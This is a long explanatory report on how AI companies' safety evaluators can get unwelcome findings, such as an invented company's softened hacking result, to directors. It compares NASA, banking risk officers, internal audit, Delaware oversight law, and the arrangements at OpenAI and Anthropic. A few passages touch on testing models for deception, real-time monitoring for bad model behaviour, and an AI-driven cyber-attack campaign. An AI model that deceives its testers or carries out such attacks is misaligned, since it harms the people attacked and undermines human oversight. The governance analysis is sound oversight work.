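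The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber hardens and would take longer to seal the joint, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On the coldest earlier flight, gas had got past the first O-ring and turned the grease behind it jet-black. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a seal at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA he could not recommend a launch.

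NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy said Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and testified that he may have said that under such a rule the shuttle might have to wait until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

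The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over their sketches and photographs again but stopped when they saw that they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president at Thiokol, called for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching and nobody polled them. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which they could not do.

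At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but that the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed a fax. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept urging Mulloy and Reinartz in person to delay the launch, but he did not persuade them.

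Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring issue resolved and a matter for his own level. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed, and Lucas saw the fax. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was not part of the reporting channel to them. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known.

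The Commission concluded that the launch was highly unlikely to have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Officials have an incentive to say after a disaster that they would have stopped it, and the managers on the call remembered it differently. Hardy said that nobody had prevented anyone from speaking. Mason said that a break in the call had brought out a neglected point, that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a study of the teleconference by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that years of flights with minor damage had led both engineers and managers to accept damage as normal.

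The engineers also had better evidence than they showed. The people on the call compared only flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The Commission counted the undamaged flights too. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%. A chart of every flight would have given the managers something much closer to the proof they were asking for.

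The silence was partly deliberate, because Mulloy and Reinartz chose to keep the argument at their own level. But the warning had already lost most of its force when Thiokol changed its recommendation, since anyone could then pass it on as a concern the experts had settled. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F, but the fax reassured him. If Lund's original chart had been sent up with the fax, Aldrich and Moore could have asked why Thiokol had changed its mind in half an hour. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after engineers' worries again failed to persuade senior managers.

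### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research team, wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It covered the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet, and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it.

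Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

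It is fair to object that a paper omits relevant earlier research, but the usual remedy is to ask the authors to add it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, also passed the conference's peer review and came out in 2021. Later in December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for papers on sensitive topics that year, and that a manager had asked researchers to strike a positive tone in another paper.

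The dispute was about publication, and a board can receive a finding that the company refuses to publish. But the dispute still matters for internal reports, because other researchers at Google saw what happened to a team leader and could infer which subjects to avoid.

### Meta's lawyers and research on children

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave the US Congress documents about the company's research on child safety in virtual reality. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto such research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. They said lawyers suggested that researchers run sensitive studies under attorney–client privilege, or describe their findings in vaguer terms and avoid words such as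 "illegal".

Sattizahn also described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording.

Meta replied that its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including work on the safety and well-being of young people. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

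The number of approved studies shows that Meta did not stop such research, but not how many proposals the lawyers rejected or what they changed in the ones they allowed. Privacy may well justify deleting a recording, but an anonymous note of what the boy had said could have preserved the warning, and the dispute is partly about whether Meta wanted such a note. Documents that whistleblowers select cannot show how common such interventions were, and legal privilege makes it harder for anyone else to find out.

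### Complaints of rushed testing at OpenAI

Current and former staff have complained for years that OpenAI leaves too little time for safety work. An Atlantic article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It portrays chief executive Sam Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the board briefly removed him in 2023.

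The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week and invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very capable AI, had resigned that May. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

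In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That answer is reasonable for tests a computer can run and score by itself, but less so for dangers that people find by exploring. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A team with a week would have missed them, and could have written an honest report that did not mention them.

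None of these accounts shows that OpenAI hid a result from its directors. In 2026, OpenAI decided to slow Astra and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that bad results can now delay its launches, at least when evaluators have had time to obtain them.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches. This work put him in a good position to know how OpenAI's test results became public documents.

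Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He thought it had worked well for chatbots, but that AI agents acting in the real world needed far more rigour. In the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has enough fail-safes to keep that mistake from causing a disaster, but he thought AI companies did not. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

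Robinson's essay is weaker evidence of suppressed findings than his job might suggest. The long extracts reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, describe haste and a lack of safety expertise, but no occasion on which OpenAI made Robinson remove or soften a result. Mowshowitz thinks the safety report on Astra, of which Robinson was the lead writer, is full of alarming material for anyone who reads it properly. If he is right, a good deal of bad news was published. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson also regretted not having stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, and said that its pace had made this nearly impossible.

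In a reply reported in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI said it was working with more external evaluators and monitoring its models in real time to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It added that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The article also mentions that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

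Robinson's colleagues disagreed about how much of the criticism was fair. Joshua Achiam, who Gizmodo reported had also resigned from OpenAI earlier in the year, called its core "substantial and correct". He thought safety practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon defended iterative deployment as a massive success, and argued that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this by releasing it.

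Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for highly capable AI until 2024, regretted helping to spread the idea of releasing AI products to learn from their use, as thezvi records. He still thinks companies should learn from real use what they cannot learn any other way. He objects to companies releasing products with flaws they already know about, which gets the products out sooner but teaches the companies little. More thorough testing would not solve this problem, because someone at the company already knows about the flaws.

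## Direct access to the board and how it has worked elsewhere

An evaluation team has direct access to the board if its head can report a finding to the directors without management's permission or editing. In the full sense, direct access also requires the directors to talk regularly with the head of the team without executives present, and to decide who holds the job, what it pays and whether the head may be dismissed.

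### Why a line on a chart is worth little

Suppose the invented company's organisation chart shows a reporting line from the head of evaluations to the board, but the chief executive's office collects the board papers, shortens them and decides who attends. The directors may still read only "limited cyber capability". The head of evaluations could telephone a director, but this would take unusual courage because the chief executive sets their bonus and could dismiss them.

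Regular private sessions make it ordinary for the head of evaluations to speak to directors alone. If they meet only when something has gone wrong, asking for a meeting amounts to accusing the chief executive. Quarterly meetings avoid this because nobody can infer anything from the fact that one took place, and a director can use them to ask what the evaluator would have put differently in the paper.

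The head of the team also needs to be able to reach a director between meetings, because a scheduled private session would probably not fall in the nine days between the bad result and the launch. The chance that it would is about 10% (9/91) with one session a quarter and about 2.5% with one a year.

### The internal auditors' standards

Internal auditors have needed direct access to the board for decades. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of internal audit reports to the board on the substance of the work and usually to the chief executive on administration. The second reporting line places the head just below the chief executive, which makes it easier to challenge other managers.

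Under the standards, the board approves the audit plan and budget and authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit. It should meet the head without management at least once a year, and the Institute considers quarterly meetings better practice. The head normally tells senior managers that such a conversation has taken place, unless it concerns misconduct by one of them. At least once a year, the head must confirm to the board that the audit team is still independent and report any incident that may have compromised that independence. The Institute's examples include managers pressing auditors to change a finding, restricting their access to records or cutting their budget until they cannot do the work.

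The protection is weakest on pay. The board only gives management its "input" on what the head of audit earns, so an executive whose department does badly in an audit may still influence the auditor's salary. The standards also let the head of audit agree with the board and management that one of these conditions is unnecessary, provided that the head records the reasons and whatever replaces it. In an organisation with no governing body, "board" can mean its chief and senior managers, which would leave little of the protection.

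Under one audit rule, if the head of audit temporarily runs another activity, an independent third party must oversee audits of that activity for the following 12 months. A similar rule for evaluators would bar anyone who designed a safeguard from overseeing tests of it for a year, long enough for about three major AI releases.

### The rules for banks' risk officers

The head of an evaluation team is more like a bank's chief risk officer than like an auditor, because the team head and the risk officer can both belong to the second line in the three lines model.

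The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) set out what banking supervisors in many countries expect, although each country decides how to apply them. A large bank's risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet it without the executive directors present. The officer should have no responsibility for earning revenue and should not hold a second job such as chief operating officer or finance chief. If a bank removes its risk officer, it should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who wants to remove an inconvenient risk officer would therefore have to explain the decision to directors, the supervisor and, to some extent, the market.

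The Basel Committee also offers a practical way to handle vetoes. Risk officers sometimes sit on the committee that approves loans, which is awkward if they later need to criticise a loan they approved. Some banks therefore let them block a loan but not approve one. An AI company could do the same with its head of evaluations, who could then object to a launch but would never have to defend having authorised it.

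American rules vary by regulator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, applies its "heightened standards" to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these standards, risk staff should tell the board about any significant difference between their view of a risk and the chief executive's (OCC, 2023). They should also report a chief executive who breaks the bank's own risk rules or fails to hold business units to them. Risk officers therefore have a duty, as well as a right, to report significant disagreements, so they do not have to decide whether each one is worth risking their career.

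The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with $100 billion or more in assets. The risk officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the committee must receive a report at least quarterly. However, the rule does not specify who may remove the officer.

| Source | Access to directors | Appointment and removal | Pay |
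|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Internal Auditors, for heads of audit | Reports directly to the board and meets it privately at least yearly | Board authorises both | Management sets it with the board's input |
| Basel Committee, for risk officers | Reports directly to the board or its risk committee and can meet it without executive directors | Board or risk committee approves both | Board or risk committee approves it |
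| OCC, for heads of risk | Unrestricted access to the board and its committees | Board or risk committee approves both | Board or risk committee approves it |
| Federal Reserve, for risk officers | Reports directly to the risk committee and the chief executive | Not specified | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk |

These rules have costs, and regulators disagree about how many banks should bear them. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The agency wanted to relieve smaller banks of the burden and let them design their own arrangements, while it focused on the banks that could do the most damage.

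When direct access to the board works well, it can be routine. In Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, one risk officer described attending his committee's meetings and sending it a monthly page of key risk measures, along with figures on competitors and the economy. Directors who see the same measures every month are more likely to notice when one changes or when someone leaves it out.

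### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better?

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 gave researchers a chance to compare banks that had organised their risk staff differently. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), covers just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank on the strength of its risk function. A bank scored higher if, for example, its risk officer was a senior executive, was paid well relative to the chief executive, and dealt with a risk committee that met often and included directors with banking experience.

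Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and better returns. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

That score mostly measures the risk officer's status. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012), examines the reporting line itself. Among the American banks studied, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as a high proportion of independent directors, did not predict better results and in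 some cases were associated with worse ones.

Both findings favour direct access, but they are correlations, and a cautious bank may be more likely both to give its risk officer high standing and to avoid bad loans. Suppose that in a crisis 50 cautious banks each lose 20% of their value and 50 bold ones each lose 60%, whatever their risk officers do. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones give their risk officers high standing, those 50 banks lose 28% on average and the others lose 52%, a gap due entirely to how cautious the banks are.

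Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by using earlier scores to predict later risk and by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in character between banks. But a bank that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and cut its risky lending in the same year. Neither study had data on what the risk officers told their directors. A powerful risk officer might make a bank safer by refusing loans, without bringing the board bad news.

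Share prices also measure only the harm to a bank's owners, so direct access could benefit the public more or less than these studies suggest.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk from 2002 to 2004 at HBOS, a large British bank formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. In evidence to a House of Commons committee in February 2009, he said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast, had a culture that discouraged challenge, and was a danger to its customers and to financial stability. He also said the minutes had not properly recorded his advice to slow down.

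In late 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, told Moore that he was losing his job. HBOS gave responsibility for risk to an executive whose background, Moore said, was in sales. Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal as a whistleblower, and the bank settled it on the condition that he stay silent. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008. Lloyds TSB took it over, and the government put in about £20 billion.

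Crosby and HBOS denied that Moore had lost his post for raising concerns and said his departure was part of a reorganisation. KPMG, an accounting firm, investigated for the bank and concluded that the evidence did not support his allegations. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had a commercial relationship with the bank. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after Moore's evidence became public, but maintained that the allegations had no merit.

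Moore's warnings matched the causes of HBOS's failure less closely than people sometimes suggest. His job covered regulatory compliance, and much of his concern was about pressure to sell to ordinary customers. HBOS failed largely because it lent recklessly to businesses, especially in property, and depended on short-term borrowing that became unavailable. He was right that the bank was growing too fast and that decisions were not challenged enough, but even if directors had followed all his advice, they might not have stopped the worst loans.

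His case nevertheless suggests that access alone is not enough. Moore had spoken to the people who were supposed to hear him, and he still lost his job when Crosby, the chief executive, decided to replace him. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the bank's central risk staff had been weak by design. Under the Basel Committee's present guidelines, directors would have had to approve the removal of a chief risk officer, announce it and explain it to the supervisor. That would have made the dismissal harder, but it would not have helped Moore if the directors agreed with Crosby.

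### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

NASA's second shuttle disaster led to a more ambitious proposal. A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email warning of possible grave danger but did not send it up the chain of command. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

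The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, traced part of the failure to how NASA funded its safety work. NASA had set up a safety office at its headquarters after Challenger, but the people who checked the shuttle's safety still got much of their funding from the shuttle programme, whose managers also had to meet the launch schedule. As before Challenger, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

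The Board recommended an independent technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Under such an authority, the manager of Challenger's boosters could not have waived the launch constraint himself.

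NASA created such an authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists. Within about a year Michael Griffin, the agency's new administrator, had reorganised it to run through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, with separate lines for safety and crew health. NASA kept the principle that people in these roles do not depend on a project for their funding and can take a disagreement with its manager as far as the administrator.

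The system had a serious test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the second shuttle flight after Columbia because more foam might break off the fuel tank. Griffin listened to their objections and decided to launch. He accepted the risk to the vehicle because he thought the crew could wait at the International Space Station for rescue if foam damaged it. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could take refuge there. The shuttle flew on 4 July and returned safely.

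The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, because a risky decision can turn out well. But the objections had reached him in full before the launch, and neither man lost his job over them. NASA had greatly improved its ability to report bad news since the night before Challenger's launch, but it had left the power to stop a launch with its administrator.

### The directors' legal duty to listen

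NASA answers to the government, but a private company's directors can face a lawsuit if they make no effort to find out about serious problems. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing in their duty of oversight.

The duty takes its name from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims over improper payments to doctors, and shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented them. The judge, William Allen, held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about the company's compliance with the law. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Even gross carelessness by directors is not enough. Delaware's Supreme Court later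 confirmed that shareholders have to show that the directors either utterly failed to set up any reporting system or had one and consciously ignored its reports.

For years courts dismissed nearly all of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a shareholder could sometimes get further. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings, including positive tests in the company's plants. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes didn't show that the warnings had reached it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food-safety rules and that managers had dealt with inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, saying in effect that directors of a company that makes only ice cream must try to monitor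 food safety themselves. The company's insurers and others later settled the case for $60 million.

Boeing's shareholders brought a similar suit after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the claim against the directors go ahead. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns. Neither the Blue Bell case nor the Boeing case went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had broken their duty.

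The duty extends to senior managers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that a company's officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. A head of evaluations who counts as an officer could therefore have a legal as well as a professional reason to take a serious finding to the board.

But directors can meet this duty fairly easily. If the invented company's board had a safety committee that received quarterly reports, the directors would almost certainly defeat a claim, even if the latest report left out the 3-in-10 result. Courts have been much more willing to find a breach when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went badly, and a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may not be illegal. The claim also belongs to the company, so any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people harmed.

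The law can change what directors ask for. Shareholders can often obtain board minutes before they sue, and in the Blue Bell case the lack of safety discussion in the minutes counted against the directors. A careful director therefore has a selfish reason to want safety discussed and recorded. But ignoring a specific warning is riskier once it is on record, so a less scrupulous board might prefer to hear about safety only in general terms.

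### An internal audit team for AI companies

Schuett proposes building a similar channel inside AI companies through internal audit, as do Gomez and colleagues. Schuett points out that part-time directors depend on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. He cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because some directors thought he had withheld important information. Most of those directors soon had to leave, and Altman returned. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether an internal audit team would have changed the outcome, but the episode shows what can happen when directors distrust their main source of information.

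In his proposal, auditors would examine how the company decides which dangers to test for, and sit in on the meetings where staff discuss the results. They could interview people and read documents to find out whether the company was following the intent of its safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements. Employees could also bring concerns to them in confidence. If a manager threatened to fire an engineer over a warning, the engineer could go to an auditor who did not work for that manager and who could take the matter to the board without making secret technical details public.

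Schuett sets out three limits. The first is that auditing can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in the methods and added weeks or months. The second is that senior management may capture the auditors, a risk that private sessions and board control over the job are meant to reduce. The third is that auditing depends on able and willing people, and very few know both auditing and AI. Companies would have to train people, and he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

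Gomez and colleagues turn the idea into four practical choices. The first is what to audit. Auditors can check the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's decision-making. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. In 2017, for example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had proper risk registers and procedures on paper but left a known software flaw unrepaired, and hackers got in through weaknesses like this.

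The paper also considers whether employees or an outside firm should do the audit work. Besides the trade-off between secrecy and independence, a hired firm can start quickly but knows less about the company and its technology than employees do. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. For AI companies, the paper favours a permanent head of audit on the staff who brings in outside specialists when needed. That arrangement makes the head's independence more important, because the same person chooses the specialists and may decide what they see.

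Access can be partial. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to check one of its open models for dangerous abilities, but did not work with the model itself. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received limited and temporary access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models. Gomez and colleagues insist that auditors who could not see enough should disclose this and give only a limited verdict. For instance, without interviews and incident records, auditors can confirm that a company has a sensible procedure, but not that anybody follows it.

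The hardest choice may be how often to audit. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, which may not be often enough for an AI company, whose risks can change quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyber-attacks that used its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. More frequent audits would keep up better with these changes, but they take time from the safety staff whose work the auditors are checking. The paper suggests annual audits of decision-making, extra audits after incidents or when a model crosses a threshold, and automatic checks where possible.

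An auditor could not complete a review of the 3-in-10 result before the launch, because even the fastest formal option, a "rapid assurance" review, takes six to eight weeks and the invented company has nine days. The head of evaluations would have to take the result to a director personally, with the kind of protection that banking rules give a risk officer. Internal audit could then check, once or twice a year, whether the head had been free to do so and whether any findings in the test logs were missing from the board's papers.

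## What reporting lines AI companies have and how they have worked

Banking rules give a risk officer direct access to directors, but AI companies have copied little of this. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compared the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It does not describe directors at any of these companies meeting privately with the head of evaluations or controlling that person's job and pay. The companies do have committees and named officers who receive test results, but they differ considerably in who receives which results and when.

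The index relies mainly on what companies had chosen to publish by 3 June 2026. The Institute also sent a questionnaire, which xAI did not answer. A company may therefore have arrangements that the index lists as missing, though outsiders cannot hold it to rules they have not seen. The Institute could not check whether companies follow their rules in practice.

### OpenAI

OpenAI followed its usual review process for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The company's Preparedness team collected the results of internal and external tests in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group read it and concluded that one version of the model had reached the High threshold. The team then wrote a second report on the safeguards, which outside testers had tried to break. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

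According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team at the start of this route, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even a reorganisation that keeps every evaluator employed can change who sets their pay and who edits their reports.

The information OpenAI's directors receive has also changed. When the company introduced its first framework in December 2023, it promised that the advisory group would send all its reports to the leaders and the board "concurrently", ETV Bharat reported. Under the 2025 version, according to the Future of Life Institute, the board's committee receives information on the process and the decisions. The committee can still reverse a decision, but a director who reads about a decision may learn less than one who reads the test report, and may learn it later.

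OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Chief executive Sam Altman was an original member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI also announced that the committee would approve the company's rules for launching models.

The committee's strongest powers come from two state governments. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and kept it under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments. These were the main ones on safety:

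- The committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receive its safety information.
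- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

OpenAI can change its own framework at any time, but if it dropped these commitments, it would have to explain why to two law-enforcement officials. The commitments also give the committee the clearest power at any of the five companies to stop a launch that the chief executive wants. The committee's independence is less clear, because nearly all of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. The public also doesn't know whether the committee has ever stopped a launch. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025, he declined to answer, saying that the committee's proceedings were confidential.

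OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, whereas the 2025 Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, staff treat a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so the ten failures in the invented company's first round would not have settled what its model could do.

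The legal framework is less firm about who must be consulted. Staff must record why a model's risks are acceptable, using the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise said that the group may carry out a review, with the foundation's committee overseeing the result. An evaluator with a bad finding would want to know when that review is required.

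### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer relies on a risk assessment when approving decisions to develop or release a model, and the chief executive has the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. Much of the evidence goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. The report describes each danger, the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

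After approving a Risk Report, the two executives promptly send it, along with their decision and the feedback from staff, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors. The directors therefore get a full account, but normally only after the executives have decided. The Future of Life Institute could not establish whether the board or the Trust can veto the decision.

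Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the decision in advance only when a major part of the case for it is that the model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risk. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, since every company in a race can make the same argument about the others.

Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Reports with a large number of its employees, so an evaluator can check whether a result is still there and how it is worded. This is a simple safeguard against the gradual softening that turned "3 of 10 attempts" into "limited cyber capability" at the invented company. OpenAI's staff can read summaries of the advisory group's results and recommendations, within the limits of confidentiality, but summaries tend to leave out such details.

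Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a bank's chief risk officer. The officer makes sure that the safety policy has enough resources, interprets its wording and receives reports that the company has broken it. Employees can instead report to an executive who does not work for the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a director. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Banking supervisors want risk officers to have no responsibility for revenue, but a founder's shares give him at least as strong an interest in the company's success as a sales target would.

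The invented company's hacking result might not follow this route, because the April 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover cyber-attacks. Anthropic handles them under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law. The Institute does not describe any similar promise in that framework to send reports to the board and the Trust. An evaluator at Anthropic would first need to know which document covers the danger they had found.

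Later in 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. A listed company must publish regular financial reports, is liable if it misleads investors, and needs an audit committee of independent directors. Federal rules require that committee to give employees a confidential way to raise concerns about accounting and auditing, but would not require the directors to hear concerns about a dangerous model.

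The listing also affected evaluators who own shares. Employees of a private company can rarely sell their shares and know only roughly what they are worth. Now evaluators can look up the price at any time and see how much a delay costs them. They could also remove this conflict of interest by selling their shares, if Anthropic allowed or required it.

The Trust's power over the board matters more than either change. Before the listing, the Trust's special class of shares entitled it to elect a majority of the directors. Going public need not end such an arrangement. Google and Facebook both listed with special shares that left their founders in control. But under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. A listing gradually replaces early investors, who accepted the Trust when they bought in,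 with people who may care only about the return.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

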